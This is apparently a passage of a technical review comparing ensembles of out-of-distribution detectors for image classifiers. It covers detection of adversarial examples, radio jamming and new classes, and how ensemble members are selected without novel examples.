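The ensemble fits a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to eight detector scores and flags inputs whose scores have a low joint density under that mixture. The fit uses only ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly, and *Expecting The Unexpected* also chooses the eight scores without novel examples. Unlike an average, a joint density can flag an unusually low energy, which may explain why the ensemble still works on PGD.

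On the transformer, the ensemble averaged 84.4%, 6.9 points higher than the best single detector, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. On attacks, the all-layer distance did better than the ensemble (85.6% against 82.7%). The ensemble's advantage is that it did not do very badly on any of the five shifts.

On the ResNet-50, the ensemble improved on the best baseline by about two points, not the 4.04 the paper claims. The ensemble averaged 73.9%, and the claimed gain is the gap to ReAct, which averaged 69.8%. But the same results table lists an average of 71.9% for SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

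The ensemble keeps most of its performance when a single Gaussian replaces the mixture of ten. The average fell by less than a point on the transformer, to 82.9%. On the ResNet-50 it fell from 73.5% to 71.9%, which is no better than SHE alone.

The eight-score ensembles are also slow, taking about 11 times as long as running the classifier. A faster version with five scores (maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy and the last-layer and all-layer distances) adds only 19% to 25% to the running time. It keeps most of the gain on the transformer, where it averaged 82.7%, but almost none on the ResNet-50, where it averaged 72.3%.

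### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied a reversed attack that makes a large, visible change to an image while the classifier keeps its original, correct answer. The attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, and requires the altered image to be at least a certain distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, the result looks like coloured noise. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered images and 8% of the most heavily altered ones, while a ResNet-18 labelled all of them correctly with nearly 100% confidence.

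At thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary images, energy and the maximum softmax probability flagged none of the altered images. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, though it flagged only 70% of house-number images, which are actually novel. It also flagged 98% of images made with ordinary PGD, while the maximum softmax probability flagged none.

This is the clearest example of a feature-based distance detecting what the logits miss, but the result does not hold for every distance or network. A nearest-neighbour detector using cosine similarity between feature vectors flagged none of the altered images either. On a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance detected only 43% to 50% of them.

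The attack may make the feature vector longer without changing its direction much, which could explain the nearest-neighbour result. A longer vector would increase the top logit and the Mahalanobis distance but leave the cosine the same. If so, dividing features by their length, which helps Mahalanobis detectors on many ImageNet networks, could remove the evidence of this attack. Borji did not test a normalized Mahalanobis distance.

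### Three signals from one classifier

*TriScore* combines three scores. The first is the energy computed after subtracting each class's average logit. On its own, this adjusted energy detected attacks no better than the standard energy, with an average AUROC of 60.8% compared with 61.0%.

The second score, the boundary probe, estimates how far an input's features would have to move before the top class lost its lead. It starts from the margin between the largest logit and the average of the next four,

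$$\Delta = f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=2}^{5} f_{(i)},$$

where $f_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest logit. It then computes the gradient $g$ of this margin with respect to the features. If the margin changed at a constant rate, the shortest move that reduced it to zero would have a squared length of

$$d^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

The score is $-\log d^2$, where $d$ is the estimated distance to the boundary, averaged over the original image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. Suppose two inputs both have a margin of 4, so the margin alone can't separate them, but their gradients have lengths of 2 and 8. Dividing margin by gradient length puts the first input 2 units from the boundary and the second 0.5, so their scores are −1.4 and 1.4.

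The third score measures how much the softmax probabilities change when the image is mirrored or cropped. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows the more they differ.

A gate then weights the scores separately for each input. It converts each score to a z-score $z_j$ and measures how far it exceeds a threshold $\kappa_j$. The threshold is the 90th percentile of ordinary data for the energy and the 70th for the other two. The final score is

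$$S = \sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}, \qquad r_j = \max(0,\, z_j - \kappa_j).$$

Suppose the thresholds are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and an input has z-scores of 0 for energy, 3 for the boundary probe and 0.5 for consistency. Only the boundary probe exceeds its threshold, by 2.5, so it gets 97% of the weight. The combined score is 2.9, while a plain average would be 1.2. When no score exceeds its threshold, the gate gives all three equal weight.

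### Ten attacks on four networks

*TriScore* compares this detector with 15 others on ten attacks. Most of the attacks can change each pixel by up to 4/255, about a third of the limit in BROAD. The networks are a ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network called RegNet, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the attacks. The PRO detector searches for the small change to each input that makes it look most familiar, then uses the changed input's score.

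| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 54.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 59.4% | 61.0% |
| kNN | 58.0% | 58.9% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| Generalised entropy (GEN) | 55.5% | 70.2% | 62.0% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| PRO | 60.4% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| Energy, GradNorm and kNN combined | 58.0% | 65.2% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 60.8% |
| GEN, kNN and maximum softmax combined | 61.1% | 71.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
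| *TriScore* | 62.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

The energy beat kNN by 11 points on RegNet but trailed it by 3 on the ResNet-50. The results for individual attacks partly explain why it trailed on the ResNet-50. On BIM, which like PGD raises the network's loss over many steps, the energy had an AUROC of 44.3% and kNN had 58.5%. The energy did better on FGSM, which takes a single step (73.5% to 63.2%), and on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The cat example followed the same pattern. RegNet did not, since the energy had an AUROC of 72.3% on BIM there. The network therefore matters as well as the attack.

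The combined score had the highest average of the 16 detectors on every network, but its lead over the best single detector was only 0.5 to 1.7 points. The lead over GEN on Swin-T was 0.4 points in a resampling test, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Two of the ten attacks also overlap, because APGD-CE is one of AutoAttack's parts. The combined score's AUROCs on those two differed by less than 0.1 points on every network.

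The gate was responsible for much of the gain. Weighting the three scores equally gave an average of 61.9%, compared with 65.8% for the gate and 61.0% for energy alone. The contribution of the other two scores is less clear because the paper's two ablations give different results. The boundary probe's AUROC on attacks is 59.5% in one and 63.2% in the other, while the consistency score's is 61.2% and 55.4%. On the ResNet-50, the boundary probe alone did better than the full combination.

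Combining existing detectors worked about as well as *TriScore*. The three-detector rows in the table come from a control test that applied the same procedure to other detectors. GEN, kNN and maximum softmax together averaged one point more than *TriScore*, although they did slightly worse on the ResNet-50 and need a bank of training features. The comparison slightly favours the controls because it reports the best of three ways of combining each trio, chosen by their results on the attacks themselves.

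The combination of energy, GradNorm and kNN averaged 60.8%, no better than energy alone. GradNorm averaged 50.1%, about the same as guessing, so it seems to have diluted the combined score. The combination still raised the worst result from 54.6% to 58.0%. Combining varied detectors can therefore help with attacks, but only if enough of the detectors respond to those attacks.

The combined score ranked eighth of 16 on ordinary images from new classes, with an average AUROC of 82.7%. Its AUROC dropped by 17 points on the attacks, while kNN and ViM each dropped by 26 to 28 points.

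### What happens at a usable threshold

A score with an AUROC of 62% to 72% catches very few attacks when false alarms must be rare. *TriScore* also reports how many attacks each score catches while flagging 5% of ordinary images.

| Network | Energy | Boundary probe | Consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| RegNet | 16.9% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
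| ViT-B/16 | 6.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Swin-T | 7.8% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 6.8% |

The combined score was never better than the best single score, and on RegNet it caught far fewer attacks. The paper calls the results "comparable", which is fair only for the ResNet-50. The combination still has some value as a hedge, because an engineer would not know in advance which score is best for a given network. On the two transformers, however, it caught hardly more than the 5% of attacks that random flagging would catch.

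Each of the three scores also caught between 2% and 9% of attacks that the other two missed. *TriScore* treats this as evidence that they complement one another, but unrelated random detectors would produce similar figures. If three detectors each flagged 5% of inputs at random, each would be the only one to flag

$$0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 4.5\%$$

of them. Ten of the twelve reported figures are below that. The two clear exceptions are the energy on RegNet, with 9.2%, and the consistency score on the ResNet-50, with 8.9%.

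### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Feature-based distances did well at detecting attacks in BROAD, but kNN and ViM did poorly in the ten-attack comparison. One likely reason is the size of the attacks. With BROAD's perturbation limit of 0.05, the energy's AUROC on PGD was 25.2% on the transformer and 18.5% on the ResNet-50. With the limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), it was 56.0% and 49.4%. A larger limit lets PGD lower the energy further, and probably also moves the features farther from their usual positions.

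The choice of layers also matters. BROAD's best result on attacks came from a distance that includes earlier layers, while the standard kNN and ViM detectors use only the penultimate features. Averaging over all layers raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on attacks by 11 points on the transformer, but by less than 3 on the ResNet-50. The first block of layers alone scored only 67.7% on the transformer, so the gain came from combining layers rather than just from using an earlier one.

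The difference cannot be due only to which layers the detectors use, because the last-layer Mahalanobis distance also did well in BROAD. On PGD attacks against the transformer, it scored 78.5%, while ViM scored 26.7% on the same images. ViM adds the energy to its feature residual, so a misleadingly low energy can cancel the evidence from the features. The ten-attack comparison did not include a Mahalanobis detector, and Borji's results show that kNN is a poor substitute for one.

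The attacks also differed. The ten-attack comparison includes two attacks designed to make the smallest possible change, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. AutoAttack also contains an attack of that kind, but BROAD keeps only the AutoAttack result that fools the classifier most confidently, which is unlikely to be the smallest change. On ViT-B/16, no detector had an AUROC above about 54% on DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, so none of these detectors is much use against the smallest attacks. Nobody has varied attack size, layers and type of distance one at a time on the same network, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The results support adding a Mahalanobis distance over several layers to the energy as protection against large attacks that raise the loss.

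### Jamming a radio link

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) combines the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance to detect radio jamming on the Wi-Fi links of industrial sensors. The jammer attacks the link, not the classifier, so a new kind of jamming is a malicious new class rather than an adversarial example. The classifier sorts short recordings of the radio channel into normal traffic and three known kinds of jamming. Bouferroum and colleagues tested the system on 15 kinds of jamming left out of training.

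The system averages three scores with equal weights. The third comes from a generative model that reconstructs each recording from patterns it learned in training. The classifier labels both the original and the reconstruction, and a large difference between the two sets of class probabilities is a sign of novelty. The ablation tests each score separately:

| Scores used | Unseen jamming flagged as unknown |
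|---|---|
| Energy | 8.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 57.2% |
| Energy and Mahalanobis | 57.8% |
| Reconstruction | 94.1% |
| All three | 97.1% |

The reconstruction score accounts for most of the combination's performance. Adding the energy to the Mahalanobis distance gained only 0.6 points, and adding both to the reconstruction score gained three. Bouferroum and colleagues do not report the reconstruction score with just one of the others, so it is unclear which of them produced the three-point gain. The full combination also reduced the share of known jamming misclassified as an unknown kind from 9.2% to 6.6%.

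The energy score was a weak signal because unseen jamming often looked like a clear case of known jamming. Among recordings that passed an initial filter for suspicious traffic, the median energy was −2.88 for unseen jamming and −2.12 for normal traffic, so the typical unseen attack looked more familiar than normal traffic.

The 97.1% reflects both averaging and an override that flags any recording whose reconstruction score exceeds 3.19, whatever the other two scores are. About 67% of the unseen recordings had a reconstruction score above 3.0, so the override could account for up to about two thirds of the detections. All the tests took place in one laboratory with one type of jammer, and the thresholds would need recalibrating at a new site.

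### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these gains holds up under adaptive attack. Both *TriScore* and Borji found that attackers who account for the detector can evade it almost completely. Bouferroum and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks evaded their system less than 2% of the time, and argue that an attacker cannot suppress all three scores at once. But the attacks they describe target components such as the classifier and the reconstruction model, and none directly targets the averaged score, so their result is weak evidence that averaging can stop an attacker who knows how the system combines its scores.

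## Does combining keep the best detector's performance on ordinary novelty?

On ordinary new classes, a good combination usually has a higher average score than any of its members, but on some datasets a single member still does better. Papers describe several different results as "outperforming" the members, so it helps to separate three standards:

1. The combination beats the average member.
2. The combination beats the best overall member, the one with the highest average over all the test sets.
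3. The combination at least matches the best member on every test set, even if that is a different member each time.

Suppose one detector has AUROCs of 95% and 75% on two test sets, and another has 75% and 91%. A combination that scores 92% and 88% averages 90%. That beats both the mean of the two detectors' averages (84%) and the better detector's average (85%), but on each set one of the detectors does better alone.

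Researchers usually identify the ensemble's best overall member from the test results, which an engineer does not have before deployment. *Fusion Under Component Failure* avoids this by choosing the best detector of AI-generated images on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. It chose the same detector in all five repetitions, and that detector was 96.4% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the ensemble. The detector had been trained on almost the same kind of fake image as in the test set.

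It is much harder for a combined detector to match its best member everywhere. Bhuyan's proof about the smallest-p rule comes closest to guaranteeing this, but it holds when detectors are compared at equal cutoffs, not at equal false-alarm rates.

### Adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence

Li and colleagues built Hybrid-Add to test whether feature-based and logit-based detectors fail on different inputs. It normalizes the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability, then adds them. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some ImageNet networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

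ViM was also inconsistent. It improved detection of Textures on many networks but did not reliably beat softmax confidence or the Mahalanobis distance elsewhere. On ImageNet-OOD, it outperformed the Mahalanobis distance for ResNets but performed about the same or worse for vision transformers.

Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of detector sometimes fail in the same ways. That may be true, but Hybrid-Add is weak evidence for it, because averaging can also fail when one score is much weaker than the other.

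### The Multi-Method Ensemble

Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reports much better results from a larger combination, MME. It multiplies several scores, and a higher product means a more ordinary input:

$$\text{MME} = e^{\,\text{SCALE} - \text{ViM}} \cdot \text{fDBD} \cdot \text{PCA} \cdot \text{CO}^{+} \cdot \text{NME}^{+}.$$

SCALE is the negative energy after feature scaling. ViM has a minus sign because a high ViM score indicates novelty. fDBD uses distances to the decision boundaries, PCA uses the error in reconstructing the features from their main directions, and NME⁺ uses the distance to the nearest class mean. CO⁺ is 2 if the logits and the nearest class mean give the same label, and 1 otherwise. On a vision transformer, the two labels agreed for 90% of ordinary images but 43% to 66% of novel ones, depending on the test set.

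ViM, fDBD and PCA use features processed with VRA, a relative of ReAct that suppresses small activations, amplifies medium ones and caps large ones.

Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that the product separates ordinary from novel inputs at least as well as its best member. The proof measures separation by the gap between the two groups' average scores,

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[S],$$

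and assumes that any two scores have at least as high a covariance on ordinary inputs as on novel ones. It follows that $V(S_1 S_2) \ge V(S_1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[S_2]$. If the last factor is below 1, the proof multiplies $S_2$ by a constant to make it at least 1.

The covariance assumption held for all 15 pairs of detectors that Rakotoarivony checked, but the measure of separation depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying a score by 10 makes the gap ten times larger without changing how the score ranks inputs, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better detection.

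Multiplying two scores can make detection worse even when the proof's assumptions hold. Suppose that $S_1$ is 3 for every ordinary input and 2 for every novel one, which is perfect detection, and that $S_2$ is 1 or 9 at random for both groups. The product is 3 or 27 for ordinary inputs and 2 or 18 for novel ones, so the gap between the group averages rises from 1 to 5. But an ordinary input with a product of 3 looks more novel than a novel input with a product of 18, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

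The case for MME therefore depends on its test results. The table gives ImageNet AUROCs for the combination and its two strongest members on the transformer. SUN is another collection of scenes.

| Novel images | BiT, SCALE | BiT, ViM | BiT, MME | Transformer, SCALE | Transformer, ViM | Transformer, MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 93.8% | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
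| Places | 89.0% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| SUN | 92.4% | 87.9% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Average | 92.8% | 89.9% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.3% |

MME had the highest average on both networks, but ViM beat it on Textures with BiT, and SCALE beat it on both sets of scenes with the transformer. Energy with VRA, which MME does not include as a separate score, averaged 94.2% on the transformer and beat MME on three of the four sets. Rakotoarivony writes that MME consistently ranks in the top three, but by FPR@95 it ranked fifth on Places with the transformer, where even the plain energy score did better (45.3% against MME's 46.7%).

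The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where MME reduced the average FPR@95 from 38.4% for ViM to 29.0%. On CIFAR-10 it gained less than a point. MME also had the best average on both near-OOD and far-OOD images for BiT, but Rakotoarivony charts only the averages, which could hide a loss on an individual set.

The ablations suggest that the combined score depends mostly on SCALE and ViM. Both are in the exponent, so a change of 3 in either score changes the product by a factor of about 20, while agreement between the two labels only doubles it. Replacing VRA with SCALE in the ViM term lowered the average AUROC on the transformer by 0.7 points. Changing how the fDBD and PCA terms processed their features made a difference of at most 0.04 points.

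Including more detectors did not help either. Adding generalised entropy reduced the average from 94.3% to 93.7%, and adding NNGuide or SHE (the stored-pattern detector) left it almost unchanged.

### Learning the combination from labelled outliers

An engineer with examples of novel inputs can fit the combination to them. In *COOD* (2024), Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues did this for classifiers that identify species in photographs. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 19 measures, including softmax confidence, nearest-neighbour distances and the length of the feature vector. Another was the taxonomic distance between the species predicted by the classifier and the species predicted from the nearest neighbours.

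With a classifier of 8,142 species, detection of non-biological ImageNet photographs rose from 54.3% to 83.3% at a threshold that flagged about 1% of correctly classified ordinary images. With a classifier of Norwegian vertebrates, detection of vertebrates not found in Norway rose from 28.7% to 65.7%.

The lower figures are for the maximum softmax probability, which was not the best detector in the combination. Softmax confidence with a higher temperature did better on average. Hogeweg and colleagues report that COOD also beat that version by a large margin, but they show the comparison only on graphs.

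The 1% limit also leaves out ordinary images that the classifier mislabelled, which made up 40% of the ordinary test images for the 8,142-species classifier. With those included, COOD and the softmax baseline each flagged about 5% of ordinary images, so the comparison between them is still fair, but their false-alarm rates are well above 1%.

A bigger problem is that the random forest was trained on 80% of the images in each outlier collection and tested on the other 20%. Like Li and colleagues' linear classifier, it may have learned quirks of those collections, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of combining detectors from that of having seen similar outliers. A fairer test would train on one collection and test on another. *TriScore* includes a logistic combination fitted in much the same way, but treats it as outside the paper's setting and reports it only for reference.

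Labels can help considerably even if an engineer uses them only to choose which detectors to combine. Dadalto and colleagues tried every subset of their 14 detectors and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the test data. On SSB-Hard, the best group of four scored 79.7%, compared with 75.8% for Fisher's method on all 14. On SSB-Easy, which contains plainly different classes, the scores were 92.0% and 91.0%.

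The two groups had no detectors in common. The best four for SSB-Hard included GradNorm, which scored only 63.3% there alone and would have been an odd choice without the test results. There are 1,001 ways to choose four detectors from 14, so the score of the best group, chosen after testing, shows what is possible but is a poor estimate of what an engineer would achieve.

Tuning a method's settings can also affect its results, though less. Rakotoarivony acknowledges that the usual evaluation protocol relies on the test data. Except at extreme values, MME's settings changed its AUROC by less than 2%, but a change within that range could still exceed its 0.1-point lead over VRA on the transformer.

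Training the classifier itself on outliers has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a varied collection of outlier images. This training improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from photographs. The training also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes.

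### Ranking signals with synthetic outliers

*Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) uses artificial outliers instead of real ones. Its detector, SPECTRE-G2, computes eight signals, including the energy, Mahalanobis distances on the inputs and on the features, and disagreement among five networks. For small tabular datasets, it adds a ninth, which measures how well each variable can be predicted from the others.

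SPECTRE-G2 ranks its eight signals by how well they separate ordinary data from artificial outliers. Some of these outliers are random noise with four times the variance of the training data, and others are points extrapolated beyond pairs of training examples. If the best signal has an AUROC of at least 0.72, the detector uses that signal alone. Otherwise, it averages the top two.

Ray reports that SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUROC on 11 of 12 kinds of anomaly, but it was compared with 12 separately trained models rather than its own individual signals. Some of the wins were also tiny, such as 0.7336 against 0.7333 on photographs with inverted brightness. On six of the 12 kinds, no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.54.

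Two of those six involve census records in which Ray changed the income labels but apparently not the inputs. Several competing detectors have identical AUROCs on both, as one would expect if the inputs were the same. A detector that uses only the inputs could not detect such a change, so those two wins mean very little.

In the ablation on synthetic data, the full system averaged 0.5975, and using only the top-ranked signal gave 0.5931. Removing any one signal lowered the average by at most 0.0018, which Ray takes as evidence that the signals are complementary. But losing one of two complementary signals should lower the average more than this, and removing a signal the detector was not using would not change it at all.

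### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how each combination does against the three standards, using AUROC except for COOD. For MME, the comparison uses its members' published results with unprocessed features, apart from SCALE.

| Combination | Beats the average member | Beats the best overall member | Matches the best member on every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method, 14 detectors | Yes, by 6.1 points | Yes, by 1.4 points | No, lost on 4 of 8 |
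| Hybrid-Add | Not reported | Not consistently | No |
| MME on BiT | Yes, by 12.7 points | Yes, by 1.3 points | No, lost on 1 of 4 |
| MME on the transformer | Yes, by 2.6 points | Yes, by 0.5 points | No, lost on 2 of 4 |
| COOD | Yes, with labelled outliers | Yes, with labelled outliers | Not shown |
| SPECTRE-G2 | Probably | Yes, by 0.4 points on one dataset | Not reported |

The averaging condition may explain the losses. Equal weighting helps when the detectors are similarly good and make different errors, and hurts when one is far better than the rest. The results for Fisher's method, which also weights detectors equally, fit this closely. The table below orders Dadalto and colleagues' eight test sets by the best detector's lead over the average detector.

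| Novel images | Average member | Best member | Best member's lead | Fisher's method compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 78.8% | 82.7% | 3.9 | +1.6 |
| Species | 83.6% | 88.2% | 4.6 | +0.5 |
| SSB-Easy | 84.7% | 89.9% | 5.2 | +1.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.6% | 92.2% | 5.6 | +0.8 |
| iNaturalist | 89.7% | 96.6% | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| SSB-Hard | 70.3% | 78.2% | 7.9 | −2.4 |
| Textures | 89.8% | 98.4% | 8.6 | −2.0 |
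| Places | 85.9% | 95.8% | 9.9 | −2.7 |

Fisher's method beat the best single detector on the four sets where that detector's lead was smallest, and did worse than it on the other four. Eight sets on one network are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern matches what the condition predicts.

The same reasoning may explain why Hybrid-Add's results varied so much between networks and datasets. Rakotoarivony reports results for both of its components, softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance. On BiT, their AUROCs on iNaturalist were similar (87.9% and 85.8%), so under the Gaussian model, averaging them would help unless their correlation exceeded 0.83. On Textures, where the AUROCs were 79.8% and 97.3%, averaging would help only if the correlation was below about 0.02. On the transformer, the correlation limits were 0.38 for iNaturalist and 0.48 for Textures, so Textures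 was the easier set to improve on.

This explanation is an interpretation, because none of these papers reports the correlations between detectors needed to test it. Li and colleagues used different networks, and Rakotoarivony gives covariances but not the variances needed to convert them to correlations.

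## How are the members of an ensemble chosen without examples of the novelty?

The best detector for one kind of novelty is often not the best for another. *M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared nine detectors on a network trained to recognise human actions in Kinetics-600 videos, using four other video collections as novel inputs. kNN, generalised entropy, the energy score and ViM each did best on one collection. Choosing the best detector for each collection would have given an average AUROC of 89.0%, compared with 86.7% for kNN throughout and 75.1% for the maximum softmax probability, so avoiding a poor detector mattered much more than finding the best one.

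An engineer who has no novel examples can't make such a comparison and has to rely on a proxy computed from the available data. A good proxy would track detection performance on novelties nobody has seen yet.

### Accuracy against diversity

Research on outlier ensembles also has to work without labeled examples. Aggarwal and Sathe note in *Theory of Outlier Ensembles* that methods that need labels in their intermediate steps do not carry over to outlier detection. *Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles* divides a detector's error into squared bias and variance, and an ensemble can reduce either.

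Suppose that each of $M$ detectors gives the ideal score plus a fixed bias $b_i$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the noise in any two detectors has correlation $r$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} b_i\Big)^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}.$$

The average of four unbiased, uncorrelated detectors with $\sigma^2 = 1$ has an error of 0.25. If we add a fifth that cannot detect the novelty and scores it 5 too low, the average bias becomes −1 and the error rises to $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$, which is worse than any of the first four alone. Diversity lowers the noise term but does not correct a member's bias.

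Rayana and Akoglu (2015), in *Less is More*, built a selection method, SELECT, around this problem. They combined five detectors that look for sudden changes in networks of contacts, such as the emails sent at Enron. One of their two selection strategies works without labels:

1. Convert all the scores to probabilities and average them. This average serves as a provisional truth.
2. Start the ensemble with the detector that correlates best with the provisional truth, giving more weight to the most anomalous items.
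3. Consider the other detectors in turn, and add one only if it brings the ensemble's average closer to the provisional truth.

SELECT did better than both an ensemble of all the detectors and an earlier method that follows almost the same steps but considers the least correlated detectors first. Rayana and Akoglu attribute the earlier method's weaker results to its search for diversity, which brings in inaccurate detectors because their errors make them disagree with the others.

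Choosing detectors by agreement can fail when most of them miss the same anomalies. At least nine of the 17 detectors in BROAD, the benchmark of five shifts, compute their scores from the logits. Selecting by their consensus could easily exclude the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, the best of the 17 on attacks. SELECT also works on data that already contain the anomalies, whereas an engineer usually has to choose a novelty detector before any novel input arrives.

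### BROAD's selection rule

*Expecting The Unexpected*, the paper that introduced BROAD, chooses its ensemble from clean ImageNet images alone:

1. Compute every detector's score on held-out images and measure how the scores vary together.
2. Discard any score that is close to chance at telling the classifier's errors from its correct answers.
3. Where several scores are highly correlated, keep the one that detects errors best.
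4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the remaining scores, using only the images that the classifier labels correctly out of a held-out set of 45,000. Misclassified images can have unusual scores even though they are in-distribution.
5. Try mixtures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 Gaussians and keep the number that detects errors best, which was 10.

The correlations differed between the two networks, so the rule produced a set for each, and the paper adds a third set for speed.

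| Set | Members |
|---|---|
| Transformer | GradNorm, ODIN, CADet, DICE, maximum softmax, maximum logit, Mahalanobis (last layer), Mahalanobis (all layers) |
| ResNet-50 | GradNorm, ODIN, CADet, ReAct, ViM, Doctor, Mahalanobis (last layer), Mahalanobis (all layers) |
| Fast | Maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis (last layer), Mahalanobis (all layers) |

ODIN is the softmax score with a high temperature and a small change to the input. CADet measures how similar an image's features remain across altered copies. DICE computes the energy after removing the head's less important weights, and Doctor estimates the chance of an error from the softmax probabilities.

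The paper gives no cut-off for "highly correlated" or "near-random", so another team following the same rule could choose different members. It discarded the first-block Mahalanobis distance, which detected errors with AUROCs of 48.2% on the transformer and 51.3% on the ResNet-50, but kept the all-layer distance, which was only slightly better at 54.9% and 54.7%. It also included both the energy and the maximum logit in the fast set, although these two scores usually rank inputs in nearly the same order.

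### Is error detection a fair proxy?

For all 17 detectors, BROAD reports both error detection on ordinary images and the average AUROC over the five shifts. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from those figures, is 0.49 on the transformer and 0.55 on the ResNet-50.

Most of that agreement comes from the worst detectors. On the transformer, the same three detectors come last on both measures, and without them the correlation falls to 0.09. On the ResNet-50, the same five come last, and without them the correlation is −0.27. Error detection therefore helped to identify poor detectors but did not help to rank the rest. On the transformer, for example, the maximum softmax probability ranked first at detecting errors but 11th across the shifts, while the last-layer Mahalanobis distance ranked 11th at detecting errors and first across the shifts.

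Choosing between whole sets has the same problem. On the transformer, the fast set was best at detecting errors (85.8%) but worst across the shifts, while the transformer's own set was worst at detecting errors (82.6%) but best across the shifts.

A likely reason is that many errors on ordinary photographs come from confusion between known classes, which affects the logits but leaves the features looking typical. A strict error-detection rule would therefore favour logit-based scores. The eight best error detectors on the transformer exclude both Mahalanobis distances, which are among the most useful scores against attacks. BROAD's ensemble kept them, presumably because they correlated weakly with the other scores.

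The proxy did work for choosing the number of Gaussians. It led to ten, which was the best setting for the transformer and within 0.1 points of the best for the ResNet-50. Error detection is also worth measuring for its own sake when the detector is meant to stop the classifier's mistakes, which Guérin and colleagues argue should be its purpose.

### What correlation on ordinary data can't reveal

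Suppose detectors A and B give independent Gaussian scores with variance 1 on ordinary inputs. Half of the novel inputs are of kind X and half are Y. In the first case, both detectors respond to X, by four standard deviations, and neither responds to Y. In the second case, A responds to X and B responds to Y. The table gives the share of novel inputs caught. Each detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs when used alone and 2.5% when used with the other.

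| | Correlation on ordinary inputs | A alone | B alone | Flag if either fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond to X | 0 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| A responds to X, B to Y | 0 | 52% | 52% | 98% |

The ordinary data are identical in the two cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish a useless second detector from an excellent one. In the error formula, correlation on ordinary inputs determines the noise term, while shared blind spots contribute to the bias term.

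High correlation can also mislead, because detectors that score ordinary images similarly can differ in how well they detect unusual ones. For each encoder, Bhuyan's two density models, one on raw features and one on scaled features, had scores with a rank correlation of about 0.92 on ordinary images. But for the ResNet-50, the scaled version detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 98.1%, compared with 92.6% for the raw version. Dropping near-duplicates saves computation and stops an average from counting the same evidence twice, but dropping the wrong one can make detection worse.

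### Profiles from ordinary data

Bhuyan also tried to predict what each encoder is good at before seeing any novel images. The first profile is the share of the variance in the log-likelihood that an image's class explains,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between classes}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

A high value of the first profile should mean that a member is sensitive to new classes that resemble the training classes, and a low value should mean that it is sensitive to broad changes, such as a switch to images of house numbers. The second profile, $\Delta\mu$, is the drop in average log-likelihood after blurring ordinary images and adding noise to them. A large drop should mean that the member is sensitive to corruption.

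The $\Delta\mu$ profile ranked all six models correctly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a fairly easy test because the corruptions include blur and noise. The $\eta^2$ profile had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AUROC on CIFAR-100, but this falls short of the usual 5% significance level for six points, and the six models are three pairs of near-duplicates.

The prediction that $\eta^2$ and AUROC would be negatively correlated on house numbers failed. Bhuyan's figures give a correlation of +0.2, and the raw ResNet-50, which had the lowest $\eta^2$, did worst. Keeping only the encoder with the highest $\eta^2$ and the one with the highest $\Delta\mu$ would have meant choosing DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 and leaving out CLIP. Without CLIP, the combination lost 12 points on house numbers.

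As a third check, Bhuyan suggests adding an encoder only if its rank correlation with those already chosen is below 0.5. All three encoders in the study pass, so this check would have kept CLIP. Because it rejects none of them, its value for choosing among a larger pool is untested.

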